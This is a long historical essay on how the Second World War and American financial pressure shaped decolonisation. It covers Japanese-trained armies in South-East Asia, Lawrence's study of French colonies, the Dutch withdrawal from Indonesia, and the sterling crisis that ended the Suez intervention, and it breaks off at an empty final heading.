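Japan also needed soldiers, so it recruited and trained local men. In October 1943 it created a volunteer force on Java called PETA ("defenders of the homeland"), which had about 37,000 men by 1945. Indonesians commanded PETA's battalions, whereas the Dutch colonial army had included many Javanese soldiers but very few Indonesian officers. PETA's officers included Sudirman, who later commanded the republic's army against the Dutch, and Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades.

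The Burmese force began earlier, when Aung San and some thirty other young nationalists trained secretly with the Japanese before the invasion. They then followed the Japanese army into Burma and recruited thousands of men on the way. Some of the recruits massacred villagers of the Karen minority, many of whom had served Britain. Japan disbanded this army in mid-1942 and trained a smaller one, which had about 10,000 men when Aung San turned it against the Japanese in March 1945.

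The British could then have arrested Aung San as a traitor, but Lord Mountbatten, the Allied commander in South-East Asia, accepted him as an ally. After the war many of Aung San's soldiers joined a private militia that answered to him. The British had no good way to suppress it, because Indian politicians would not let them use Indian troops. Burma became independent in January 1948.

Japan also recruited from among its prisoners. A captured officer, Mohan Singh, began to form an Indian National Army from the Indian soldiers who had surrendered in Malaya and Singapore. He fell out with the Japanese over their intentions and disbanded it in December 1942. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of Congress who had escaped from India in 1941, rebuilt it the following year and added Indian civilians living in South-East Asia. At its largest it had about 40,000 members, some of whom had joined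 out of conviction and others to escape the prison camps.

The Indian National Army (INA) did little harm to Britain on the battlefield. Several thousand of its men joined Japan's invasion of north-eastern India in 1944, which ended in a disastrous retreat. Britain's trouble began in November 1945, when the British Indian Army tried three INA officers for waging war against the king. The defendants were a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, and the trial took place in Delhi's Red Fort, the palace of the Mughal emperors. Congress had opposed an alliance with Japan, but it organised their defence, and large crowds demonstrated in Calcutta and other cities.

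The court sentenced the three to transportation for life. In January 1946 the commander-in-chief, Sir Claude Auchinleck, set the sentences aside because he feared how his own Indian troops would react if he carried them out. The naval mutiny followed in February.

### What Japanese rule cost

The people who gained this leverage suffered terribly in the process, and few had any choice. After taking Singapore, Japanese soldiers rounded up Chinese men and killed those they suspected of hostility. Estimates of the dead range from 5,000 to 50,000. The army forced women from across the region into military brothels. About 200,000 Asian labourers worked on the railway between Thailand and Burma alongside some 60,000 prisoners of war, and far more labourers than prisoners died.

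The Japanese took millions of people on Java for forced labour and shipped at least 200,000 of them to other islands and countries. Most of those sent abroad never returned. Sukarno, the nationalist leader who later became Indonesia's first president, helped with recruitment. Roshwald also notes that the conquest cut the region off from its Western export markets and that Japan's wartime controls gave farmers little reason to produce. Estimates of deaths from hunger on Java in 1944 and 1945 run to over two million. A famine in northern Vietnam killed about a million people, by the most common estimate, after Japanese and French officials had requisitioned rice and Allied bombing had cut the transport routes from the south.

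During the Vietnamese famine, the Viet Minh, a Communist-led independence movement that Ho Chi Minh founded in 1941, led villagers in breaking into granaries. In many districts, these raids won the movement more support than its speeches had.

### August 1945

Japan removed the French from power in Indochina only near the end of the war. The Japanese feared that French officers would help an Allied landing, so on 9 March 1945 they attacked the French garrisons, interned the officials and then had the Vietnamese emperor, Bao Dai, declare the French protectorate over. The French security police had confined the Viet Minh mainly to the mountains near the Chinese border. With those police gone and too few Japanese troops to watch the villages, the Viet Minh had five months to expand before Japan surrendered.

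Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, sooner than the Allies had planned for. That day they transferred Java from General MacArthur's command to Mountbatten's, which was short of ships and knew little about conditions there. MacArthur also forbade landings until Japan had signed the surrender, which it did on 2 September.

The nationalists used the delay to declare independence. Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta did so in Indonesia on 17 August, under pressure from young radicals who had kidnapped them the day before. In Vietnam, the Viet Minh took over Hanoi on 19 August, Bao Dai abdicated, and Ho Chi Minh declared independence on 2 September.

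The first British battalion landed at Jakarta at the end of September. By then the Indonesian republic had a constitution, a cabinet and provincial governors, and its supporters ran railways, radio stations and post offices in much of Java. It had few weapons at first, since the Japanese had disbanded PETA and collected its rifles within days of the surrender. But many Japanese units later let Indonesians take their arms. In Surabaya, Java's main naval port, the Japanese commander handed over his stocks in early October. The British attacked the city in November with tanks, aircraft and warships. It took them about three weeks to capture it, and thousands of Indonesians died.

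### Lost prestige, or guns, offices and time

One explanation for these events is that the Europeans lost prestige. Asians had watched an Asian army beat them and march them into camps, and no longer thought of their old rulers as superior or invincible. Another explanation is that the occupation left nationalists with weapons, military training, government jobs and several weeks without a colonial police force.

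Both explanations may be true, but they imply different patterns. If prestige mattered most, ruling should have become harder wherever people heard about the defeat, soon after they heard and whether or not foreign troops came. If practical gains mattered most, the outcome should have depended on what the occupier left behind and how quickly the old ruler returned.

In Indochina, France lost its prestige in June 1940 but kept its police and officials until March 1945. Vietnamese Communists rebelled twice in the autumn of 1940, first in the northern district of Bac Son and then in the south, and the French crushed both risings. France's defeat in Europe may well have encouraged the rebels, but they succeeded only after the French administration had gone.

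Hong Kong is a contrasting case. Britain lost it on Christmas Day 1941, as humiliatingly as it lost Singapore, but returned quickly after Japan surrendered. Franklin Gimson, the colony's senior interned official, walked out of his camp and set up a provisional government. A British fleet arrived on 30 August 1945, and Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997. The speed of Britain's return is only part of the explanation, because China's claim to the territory also made an independence movement unlikely.

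Eastern Indonesia supports the same conclusion. Australian troops landed on Borneo before the surrender and reached the other eastern islands soon after it, with Dutch officials close behind, and the republic was much weaker there than on Java. But the Japanese navy, which had governed the east, had allowed less political activity than the army allowed on Java, so nationalists there were also weaker to begin with.

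Malaya fits neither explanation well. Britain suffered its worst defeat there, and several thousand armed guerrillas, mostly Chinese and led by the Communist Party, controlled many towns for some weeks after Japan's surrender. Yet the party's leaders chose to cooperate with the returning British, and the guerrillas disbanded in December 1945. Many Malays feared the guerrillas more than they feared Britain. The Communists took up arms again in 1948, but by then the British had rebuilt their police and army.

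On this evidence, the practical gains look more important than prestige, provided that a movement exists and its leaders decide to use them. Prestige is harder to dismiss if it means collaborators' expectations about who would be in charge next year. Personnel records might settle the matter. Prestige mattered a lot if Javanese officials stopped obeying the Dutch as soon as they had seen them beaten, but not if they switched only when armed republicans held their district.

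### Eleven occupied colonies and twenty-one others

The French empire offers a broader test, because everyone in it could learn of France's defeat in 1940 but foreign troops entered only some colonies. According to the historian Leonard V. Smith, France had preserved its authority between the wars through repression and military force, without much trouble. In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, Lawrence (2013) asks when and where people in the colonies began to protest for national independence. She distinguishes this from the older demand for equal rights under French rule.

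Lawrence argues that people turned to nationalism where France refused them political equality, and then held mass protests when something disrupted French authority in their territory. Such disruptions, in her account, included foreign invasion or occupation and a French decision to grant autonomy or leave.

Without such an opening, protest was dangerous and hard to organise. Lawrence read 263 monthly French reports on Morocco, and 71 of them mention the authorities jailing, exiling or attacking activists. Officials also failed to see trouble coming. In November 1942, when American troops landed in Morocco, French administrators wrote that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". In January 1944 Moroccans formed an Independence Party, and crowds across the country demanded an end to French rule.

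*Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015) is a debate about the book between Lawrence and its reviewers. One reviewer, the political scientist Paul MacDonald, cites the book's finding that nationalist outbursts occurred in nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War, but in none of the 21 that stayed under French control.

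How likely is that by chance? Suppose that nine outbursts fell at random among 32 colonies. There are 28,048,800 ways to choose nine colonies out of 32, and only 55 of them put all nine among the occupied eleven:

P = C(11, 9) / C(32, 9) = 55 / 28,048,800 ≈ 1 / 510,000

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

This figure overstates the case, partly because it counts every colony as a separate trial although their outcomes were linked. In a single campaign that began on 8 June 1941, British, Australian, Indian and Free French troops took both Syria and Lebanon from a Vichy garrison that British Military History's *Middle East 1930* puts at about 35,000. One landing brought the Allies to both Morocco and Algeria. Many of the colonies that France kept belonged to two African federations, each under a single governor-general. Protesters also learned from those in neighbouring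 colonies.

Some of the unoccupied colonies were also unlikely to rebel in any case. Leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted full status as French departments, and France granted it in 1946. MacDonald writes that political rights also kept calls for independence quiet in Polynesia and New Caledonia.

MacDonald writes that Lawrence compares 35 colonies and territories, but the eleven and 21 add up to only 32. Neither his review nor her reply explains the other three. They could be cases that were hard to classify, which would matter if they had protests without an occupation.

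The table shows how much these problems could change the odds. The last row uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens if colonies that shared an invasion or a governor count as one case.

| Assumption | Outbursts in occupied colonies | Outbursts in unoccupied colonies | Chance of a split at least this lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures as MacDonald gives them | 9 of 11 | 0 of 21 | 1 in 510,000 |
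| Leave out six territories with political rights, if all were unoccupied | 9 of 11 | 0 of 15 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Add the missing three as unoccupied colonies that all had outbursts | 9 of 11 | 3 of 24 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Count linked colonies together (invented numbers) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 1 in 270 |

Chance remains a poor explanation even in the last row. A more serious difficulty is that generals did not choose colonies at random. Japan wanted Indochina for its rice and rubber and for its supply route to China. The Allies wanted North Africa as a way back into Europe. Armies tend to want large, well-connected places, where nationalists might also find it easier to organise. Lawrence found no clear link between protest and the size of a colony's towns, which slightly eases this concern. Also, neither Japan nor the Allies invaded because of local protests, so the protests cannot have caused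 the occupations.

Her monthly data on Morocco from 1934 to 1956 are better evidence because they compare one colony with itself over time. Nationalist events were more frequent in months when French authority was disrupted, and more of them were large demonstrations. In settled months, activists tended to use religious and secular holidays as cover. Morocco's geography and its long history with France were the same in both kinds of months, though something else could have changed when French authority was disrupted.

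*Vichy in the Tropics*, a history by Eric Jennings, explains Madagascar and Indochina differently. The Vichy regime brought a harsher colonialism there and celebrated tradition and authority, which Jennings thinks revived local nationalism. Vichy rule may have contributed, but Vichy also governed French West Africa until late 1942. No foreign army occupied that federation, and Lawrence counts no nationalist outburst there during the war.

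In her reply to the reviewers, Lawrence also points out that France's defeat did not produce nationalist protests in the colonies it still controlled, and that France regained control of most of the others. Because people in Dakar knew about the fall of Paris as well as people in Hanoi did, this is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument about lost prestige.

Morocco doesn't fit the practical explanation neatly either. The American landings left French officials and police in their posts and gave Moroccan nationalists no army and few offices. The landings may have helped the nationalists in less tangible ways, such as by making them doubt how far France could go with American troops watching, or hope that the United States would take their side.

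### India, Malaya and the date of independence

MacDonald doubts that the pattern holds outside the French empire. Britain kept control of India throughout the war, yet widespread nationalist protests broke out there immediately afterwards. Japan occupied Malaya, but Britain quickly restored its authority there and calmed demands with constitutional concessions.

Lawrence replies that Malaya and Burma did have nationalist movements after the Japanese invasion. Britain regained control of Malaya, but that doesn't set it apart, because France did the same in Algeria and Madagascar. India's mass movement was under way long before 1939, and a movement that has already started can survive without a new disruption. She adds that other shocks can create openings.

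The reply about Malaya convincingly defends her claim, which is about protest. The reply about India is reasonable but narrows her argument. If movements can begin in other ways and then keep going, foreign occupation is one route to mass nationalism, and India, the largest colony in the world, took a different one. The French colonies may also have depended more on outside shocks because French police left so little room for politics in ordinary times, whereas India had elections and a legal national party.

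Lawrence also makes clear that she is explaining protest, not independence. The dates below test the prediction that occupied territories would become independent sooner.

| Ruling state | Territories that foreign forces occupied | Territories they did not occupy |
|---|---|---|
| France | Syria and Lebanon 1946; Laos and Cambodia 1953; Vietnam 1954; Morocco and Tunisia 1956; Madagascar 1960; Algeria 1962 | Guinea 1958; most of West and Equatorial Africa 1960; Martinique and Guadeloupe still French |
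| Britain | Burma 1948; Malaya 1957; British Somaliland 1960; Singapore 1963 | India and Pakistan 1947; Ceylon 1948; Gold Coast 1957; Nigeria 1960 |
| Netherlands | Indonesia 1949 | Suriname 1975 |
| Portugal | Timor 1975 | Angola and Mozambique 1975 |

The French record fits this prediction fairly well, apart from Madagascar and Algeria. In Algeria nearly a million European settlers opposed independence, and France fought for almost eight years to stay. The British record hardly fits. Malaya became independent in the same year as the Gold Coast, which no enemy had reached. Singapore left British rule in 1963 by joining Malaysia. In the Philippines, an American law of 1934 had already set a timetable that led to independence in July 1946, and Japan's conquest did not change the date.

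Indonesia and Portuguese Timor are the most instructive pair because Japan held both for more than three years. Indonesians had formed nationalist parties by the 1920s, and by 1945 they also had trained soldiers and their own government. The Dutch recognised that government only after four years of fighting and negotiation. In Timor the occupation killed at least 40,000 people, but there was no nationalist party, and the Japanese raised no national army. The Portuguese governor had stayed in the capital under Japanese guard. He took back control in September 1945, and Portugal ruled for another thirty years.

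## When the ruling state needed another country's money: Indonesia and Suez

In December 1948 the Dutch army took Yogyakarta, the capital of the Indonesian republic, and captured its president and prime minister. A year later the Netherlands gave up the colony. In November 1956 British and French troops took Port Said, at the northern end of the Suez Canal, within two days, and by Christmas they had left. Neither the Indonesian nor the Egyptian army had driven out the European forces, but the Netherlands and Britain both needed American money, and the American government objected to what they were doing.

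Egypt had been formally independent since 1922, and the last British soldiers had left their base beside the canal in June 1956 under an agreement with the Egyptian government. Britain and France therefore retreated from a reoccupation they had just begun rather than from a colony. Suez is good evidence about how a creditor can make a state withdraw its troops, but only indirect evidence about how colonies became independent.

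### From the Dutch offensive to the transfer of sovereignty

The Dutch had expected Indonesia to help pay for their recovery from the Second World War. A 1945 estimate put the colony's contribution at almost 14 per cent of prewar Dutch national income, according to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of an article by the economic historian Pierre van der Eng. In April 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, warned that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left Indonesia. That July the Dutch army seized much of the productive land on Java and Sumatra, partly to convince the United States that the colony was stable enough for a loan. The offensive failed to bring the expected economic gains and won the Indonesian republic sympathy abroad.

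In April 1948 the United States began the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to rebuild Western Europe. The agency in charge, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), set aside a separate sum for Indonesia, though the Netherlands formally received the money. American officials thought Europe would recover faster with Indonesian rubber, tin and oil.

These officials had mostly avoided a quarrel with the Dutch, whose cooperation they wanted in Europe. Then in September 1948 the republic's army put down a Communist revolt at Madiun, in eastern Java. *American Visions of the Netherlands East Indies/Indonesia* (Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg, 2002) describes how Washington gradually came to see the republic's leaders as its best protection against a Communist Indonesia.

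On 7 December, with Dutch forces preparing to attack again, the State Department warned the Dutch government in a note that an offensive would "jeopardize continuance" of Marshall aid to the Netherlands as well as to Indonesia. The Dutch ambassador, Eelco van Kleffens, complained to the under secretary of state, Robert Lovett. The next day the Americans replaced the note with a milder one that left out the threat to the Netherlands' own aid. The new Dutch prime minister, Willem Drees, remarked with some glee that superpowers rarely took back diplomatic notes.

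The ECA gave a quieter warning on 10 December, when it told the Dutch representative that it would carefully review any part of a new $74 million allotment meant for Indonesia, as Lovett (1948) reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*. A week later George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, advised his superiors to cut off the money for Indonesia if necessary but to keep paying the Netherlands, because he thought stopping that larger programme might damage the whole Marshall Plan. He also thought the fall of the republic's moderate leaders would hurt the United States more than the fall of the Dutch cabinet.

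The Dutch attacked on 19 December. Three days later the ECA suspended new aid to Indonesia. It said the decision "does not affect the E.C.A. programme for the Netherlands", according to a report from Australia's embassy in Washington to the Department of External Affairs (1948).

By then the United States had already allocated $61,790,958 of about $64 million in aid to the colony, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Marshall Aid Halted* (1948), so only two or three million dollars remained to withhold. Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg call the measure largely symbolic, which is nearly right. But the ECA also barred new contracts under authorisations it had already issued, so the Dutch could not use authorised money they had not yet committed to orders. Goods already under contract or at sea were still expected to arrive.

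The Dutch offensive angered Americans much more than the suspension suggests. Dutch diplomats in Washington had claimed that the attack surprised them too, but Dean Rusk, a senior State Department official, then learned that his wife had heard Dutch women discussing the plan over lunch the week before. Senators called for an end to all aid to the Netherlands. On 28 January 1949 the United Nations Security Council, with American support, called on the Dutch to free the republic's leaders, let them govern again from Yogyakarta, and transfer sovereignty by 1 July 1950.

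In February Senator Owen Brewster of Maine began a campaign in Congress to stop Marshall aid to the Netherlands itself. The Truman administration opposed Brewster's amendment but had found another form of pressure. The Netherlands was about to join NATO and hoped to receive American weapons under the Military Assistance Program. On 5 March the American envoy Averell Harriman told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that the United States might have to refuse the Netherlands military equipment until it settled with the Indonesians. Acheson (1949), in *The Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*, nevertheless instructed the chief American diplomat in Indonesia to avoid using the military aid as direct leverage. When the Dutch had asked about the timing, Washington had assured them that it was not a "big stick".

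On 31 March, days before the signing of the North Atlantic Treaty, Stikker called on the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to ask whether the Americans meant to single out the Netherlands. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), Acheson answered that Americans believed "the Dutch were wrong" and that this belief now gravely endangered Marshall aid to the Netherlands. He said that even if Brewster's amendment failed, the same objection would come up when Congress voted on the money for Marshall aid, and again when it voted on military aid. Without a settlement in Indonesia, he said, there was "no chance whatever" that Congress would pay for Dutch weapons.

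Stikker said that his government might then reconsider signing the treaty. Acheson replied that the treaty was valuable even without weapons, because the United States was promising to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. Van Kleffens said the Dutch could accept conditions on aid if they applied to every recipient. Acheson answered that the issue was one of "hard political facts", not principle. As the meeting ended, Stikker asked whether to give his speech at the signing in English or Dutch.

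He signed on 4 April. Two days later the Senate adopted a version of Brewster's amendment that did not name the Netherlands. The Gisborne Herald's *Senate Amends Aid Bill Extension* (1949) reports that it would end aid that conflicted with American obligations towards a state facing United Nations "preventive or enforcement action". The Security Council had taken no such action against the Dutch, so they lost no aid immediately, but Brewster still expected the vote to have a persuasive effect on them.

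On 7 May the Dutch agreed to let the republic's government return to Yogyakarta. Beel, by then the senior Dutch official in Indonesia, resigned. Sukarno and Hatta returned to their capital in July, and a conference at The Hague settled the terms between August and November. The Netherlands transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949 but kept western New Guinea.

### Whether the threat moved the Dutch

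The usual account is that the Dutch left Indonesia because they would otherwise have lost their Marshall aid. USINDO, a society for relations between the United States and Indonesia, attributes the final decision to the American threat. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *Showdown in the East Indies* describes the Dutch as choosing between restarting negotiations and risking all further financial and military aid.

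*Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* (Van der Eng, 1988) rejects this account, based on Dutch cabinet minutes and American diplomatic papers. The offer of Marshall aid in June 1947 did not prevent the first Dutch offensive a month later, nor did an apparent threat in December 1948 to stop the aid prevent the second.

This is convincing about December. Dutch ministers had just seen the Americans withdraw their strongest warning within a day, so they had good reason to doubt that Washington would act on it. They were right, since aid to the Netherlands itself never stopped.

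But a threat that fails to prevent an attack may still help to end the occupation that follows. Van der Eng disagrees with the usual account on this less than the abstract suggests. In the Cultural Centre's summary, Dutch thinking changed early in 1949, partly from fear of losing future economic and military aid. Another reason was that Hans Hirschfeld, an influential Dutch official, told ministers at the start of February that the Netherlands could protect its investments without governing Indonesia. It needed guarantees for Dutch property and for the right to send profits home, which an independent Indonesia could give in a treaty.

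Hirschfeld argued from Dutch business interests, which suggests an internal cause. But he was also the government's commissioner for the Marshall Plan, and few people in The Hague knew better what a break with Washington would cost. It is hard to say whether his colleagues would have listened to him if American aid had been safe.

American diplomatic telegrams help establish the order of events. On 23 February Stikker gave foreign ambassadors a new plan. Baruch judged that it was the most Stikker could manage against resistance in the cabinet, in parliament and from Beel (Baruch, *The Ambassador in the Netherlands (Baruch) to the Secretary of State*, 1949). When Van Kleffens delivered the plan in Washington, he admitted that it seemed to reject the return of the republic's government to Yogyakarta (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*, 1949). Yet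 by 12 March Stikker had made informal proposals on that return, which the State Department welcomed (US State Department, *The Department of State to the Netherlands Embassy*, 1949).

Acheson's famous warning of 31 March therefore cannot have started the change. Harriman's warning of 5 March came between the two proposals, so it might have contributed. But the Security Council was making the same demand, and Stikker may have made up his mind earlier. Stikker still insisted on conditions for the republic's return when he met Acheson, but the Dutch and the republic reached a deal five weeks later.

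The war was also going badly for the Dutch. They held the towns, but Indonesian guerrillas held much of the countryside, and almost half of all Dutch casualties in the four-year conflict came in 1949. Even so, Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg say the settlement came quickly largely because the Dutch recognized that they would have to give in to American pressure. That seems a fair explanation of the speed, but it would be harder to defend as the reason the Dutch left at all, since they would have faced the guerrillas and the Security Council whatever Congress did.

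### A pound worth $2.80

Britain's weakness in 1956 was its currency. Under the monetary system of the time, governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and since 1949 Britain's rate, or parity, had been $2.80 to the pound. When people sold more pounds than others wanted to buy, the Bank of England had to buy the surplus with dollars from its reserves.

Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains why the British government would not let the pound fall. A cheaper pound would have raised the price of everything Britain bought in dollars, including the oil it would need from the Americas if the canal closed. And if Britain had devalued again, only seven years after the last devaluation, members of the sterling area might have moved their reserves elsewhere, and the area could have broken up.

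The Bank therefore tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve. No law or calculation required that amount, but bankers abroad knew roughly how much Britain considered safe, and the Bank expected them to take anything lower as a sign that devaluation was near. They would then sell their pounds at once, making devaluation more likely. The government published the reserves every month, so it could not hide a fall for long.

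Britain earned more abroad than it spent throughout 1956 and 1957, but it was still vulnerable to bets that the pound would be devalued. Anyone who sold pounds at $2.80 could buy them back for less after a devaluation, and would lose very little if none came. Importers and exporters could make the same bet through their ordinary business, by paying dollar invoices early and delaying the conversion of their dollar earnings into pounds.

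### From the landings to the withdrawal

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956. Britain and France owned most of its shares. While their diplomats negotiated, the two governments planned an attack with Israel, and the three secretly agreed on the plan on 24 October. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then demanded that both sides withdraw from the canal. When Egypt refused, they began bombing the country, supposedly to separate the armies and protect shipping.

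Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, expected American help with the cost. He had talked to George Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, in Washington in late September and went home confident, although Humphrey had promised nothing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, but Macmillan didn't borrow from it while the Americans still had no particular reason to object. France did arrange an IMF credit that October.

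On 30 October Macmillan told the Cabinet that Britain could not afford to alienate the Americans more than was "absolutely necessary", according to The Spectator (1996). President Eisenhower was furious. He was a week away from an election, and his allies had not told him of the plan. On 2 November the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American resolution calling for a cease-fire and the withdrawal of foreign forces. British and French paratroops landed on 5 November, and the main force arrived by sea the next day. The British Cabinet agreed to a cease-fire that morning, and it took effect at midnight, when the troops were about a quarter of the way down the canal.

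Macmillan assumed that the Americans would now help, but they had expected Britain to comply with the whole resolution, including withdrawal. Humphrey replied that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". The Eisenhower administration also held back a plan to send emergency oil to Europe. Europe needed the oil because the Egyptians had blocked the canal with sunken ships and saboteurs in Syria had cut the main pipeline from Iraq.

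The drain on the reserves continued after the cease-fire. The table starts from the end-of-June figure that Macmillan gave Parliament (Hansard, 1956). The September and October losses come from *A War on Two Fronts*, an online essay by eoinaldo, and the dates within November come from Kunz (1990), a historian of the crisis's finances.

| 1956 | Britain's gold and dollar reserves |
|---|---|
| 30 June | $2,385 million held |
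| September | $57 million lost |
| October | $84 million lost |
| First week of November | $85 million lost |
| 1–16 November | $200 million lost |
| All of November | $279 million lost |
| 30 November | just under $2,000 million held |
| December, as forecast on the 1st | at least $300 million more to lose |

The underlying losses were larger than the June and November balances suggest. Not counting the dollars Britain received from selling the Trinidad Oil Company, The Spectator (1956) put the four-month fall at over $600 million.

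Macmillan tried to see Humphrey in person but failed, so on 22 November he sent a telegram, which the National Archives reproduces in *Suez and the United States* (Macmillan 1956). He wrote that an economic disaster for the free world would be "a major victory for the communists", but this did not persuade Humphrey.

On 1 December Macmillan told his colleagues that the reserves had fallen just below the $2 billion floor, according to the UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (1956). Britain also had to find $180 million that month for its postwar American loan and $70 million for a European payments scheme. Macmillan expected no fundamental improvement without normal relations with the United States, money from the IMF and a waiver of interest on the American loan. Humphrey had just sent a message that made the waiver look more likely. Britain was therefore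 asking its largest creditor for new money partly to pay instalments on an earlier loan.

Macmillan was due to publish the November loss on 4 December. Unless he could announce a rescue at the same time, the parity would probably not hold. On 3 December the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that British troops would leave Egypt. Two days earlier the Cabinet had discussed the wording and wanted the statement to end on a "positive note of successful achievement".

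When Humphrey returned from holiday on 3 December, British officials went to ask him how much they could now expect. For weeks he had warned them not to ask the IMF for more than $561 million, the most Britain could draw without a special arrangement, because a larger sum might start a run on the Fund itself. He repeated the warning at the start of the meeting, then abruptly proposed that Britain take the $561 million at once and arrange another $739 million as standby credit, to draw later if needed. The total of $1.3 billion equalled Britain's entire IMF quota, its subscription to the Fund. Boughton reports that Humphrey wanted to convince the world that sterling could withstand any attack.

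When Macmillan told the House of Commons about the $279 million loss the next day, members let out "low, involuntary whistles of dismay", Time reported. But he also said that Britain was about to approach the IMF. The Fund's rules forbade lending to finance a large and sustained outflow of capital, and its staff acknowledged in their report that the loan was for this purpose. The board approved it anyway, with only Egypt abstaining. The last British and French troops left Egypt on 22 December.

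### What Macmillan told the Cabinet

Most accounts of the cease-fire give Macmillan the leading role. According to his authorised biographer, he told the Cabinet on 6 November that Britain had lost £100 million, or $280 million, in the past week. He also described heavy selling of pounds in New York, including by the Federal Reserve Bank, and said that the United States would block an IMF loan until Britain stopped fighting.

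Kunz found that only the statement about the IMF was true. The real loss for the first week of November was $85 million, less than a third of what Macmillan is supposed to have said. Official American holdings of sterling hardly changed between September and December, and the first recorded heavy sales in New York were on 20 and 21 November.

The difference mattered a great deal for a decision on 6 November. Judging by its reserves at the end of the month, Britain must have begun November with a little under $2,280 million. A loss of $280 million would have put it at the $2 billion floor that morning. The true loss left it with under $200 million to spare, enough for roughly two more weeks at about $12 million a day.

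Kunz concludes that Macmillan knowingly misled his colleagues, which is possible. He had been one of the keenest supporters of the invasion, and a shocking figure would have made his change of mind easier to explain. Few of his colleagues could check what he said, and R. A. Butler, who was best able to, had never liked the operation.

Two details make the accusation less certain. By Kunz's own account, officials gave Macmillan the $85 million figure on 7 November, a day after the meeting, so he may have been working from a worse or vaguer figure. The $280 million figure is also almost identical to the loss for the whole of November. The evidence for what he said comes from memoirs and biographies written years later, and their writers could have given the month's total as the first week's loss.

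Whatever Macmillan said can explain only the cease-fire, because ministers had accurate figures when they ordered the withdrawal in early December. If they did believe a false figure at the time of the cease-fire, they stopped the advance perhaps two weeks before their finances required it.

### Soviet threats and American money

Late on 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, and hinted that a stronger power might use rockets against Britain. The Soviet army was crushing an uprising in Hungary that week. In Egypt and elsewhere, many people believed the Soviet letter had stopped the war.

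Eden's memoirs treat the run on the pound as a greater danger than the Soviet threats. He had good reason to avoid saying that he had given in to Moscow, but the timing supports his account. The Soviet government repeated its threats after the cease-fire and talked of sending volunteers to Egypt, but British troops stayed for four weeks. They left when the reserves reached the floor and the date for publishing the reserve figures approached.

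The three invaders faced different pressures. Boughton notes that speculators were no real threat to France or Israel, whose currencies were not convertible. The French government had received a Soviet letter like Eden's but still wanted to advance towards the southern end of the canal. It stopped because it could not continue without the British, who commanded the joint force. Israel received the most menacing of the three Soviet letters. It agreed in principle within days to leave, but its last troops did not leave Egypt until 12 March 1957, according to Breuss-Burgess's *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*. By then Eisenhower had also threatened Israel with sanctions.

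The Soviet Union may still have influenced the result through Washington. Eisenhower feared that Arab governments would turn to Moscow if the United States appeared to back a colonial war. Without the Soviet rivalry, Egypt would have mattered less to him, and he might have been more willing to forgive his allies and lend them the money.

### When a creditor can make a ruler leave

Withholding money puts pressure on a ruling state only if it can't get the money elsewhere in time. Britain needed dollars by 4 December, and only the United States could supply them or persuade the IMF to. The Dutch needed dollars over several years to rebuild their country, and weapons for longer than that. Their dependence was just as real, but they had no equivalent of Britain's monthly reserve figures. The closest was the congressional calendar, which Stikker clearly had in mind when he asked what would happen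 if there was no settlement by June.

Dependence alone was not enough to make a ruling state give way, however. The Netherlands relied on Marshall aid as much in December 1948, when it ignored the American warnings, as it did the following spring. In December, the United States had difficulty using that dependence because stopping the aid would have damaged Western Europe's recovery and given every other recipient reason to see the Marshall Plan as a means of coercion. A threat to withhold money works only if the creditor can withstand the consequences and the debtor knows it can.

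Military aid was easier to withhold because it had not started. Humphrey was in an even stronger position, since he only had to do nothing while Britain's reserves fell. He worried about a run on the IMF, and a collapse of sterling would have hurt American interests in Europe, but it would have hurt Britain sooner and much more.

India, by contrast, was in no position for such a quarrel in 1947, although Britain owed India far more than it borrowed from the IMF in 1956. Egypt was also one of Britain's creditors, and in July 1956 Britain froze Egypt's accounts in London.

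The creditor also needs its own reason to care, and neither the Indonesians nor the Egyptians could simply create one. American officials backed the republic in Indonesia once they believed that it would resist communism and that the Dutch could not hold the country. In the same period the United States paid for much of France's war in Indochina, where the independence movement was Communist. At Suez, Eisenhower had several reasons, including Arab opinion, the standing of the United Nations and his anger that his allies had deceived him.

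Subject peoples had some influence over this last condition. The republic's leaders fought the Communists at Madiun for their own reasons, but the victory also made them more useful to Washington. On 13 December 1948 Hatta offered the Dutch further concessions, which the State Department took as evidence that he was reasonable. When the Dutch attacked six days later, people who had until recently been on their side saw them as aggressors.

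Both states also lost fairly little by withdrawing. Britain gave up a strip of land it had held for a month and in return received $1.3 billion in credit. The Dutch kept their businesses in Indonesia and went on collecting profits until the Indonesians seized the firms in 1957. With American mediation, Indonesia also took over about 4.3 billion guilders of the colonial government's debt, some of which had paid for the war against the republic. Washington wanted a stable, non-Communist country open to Western business, and the settlement served that purpose at the Indonesians' expense. A ruler with more to lose by leaving, such as one with a million settlers in the colony, could have held out against much heavier pressure.

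### Whether Suez hastened the end of the British Empire

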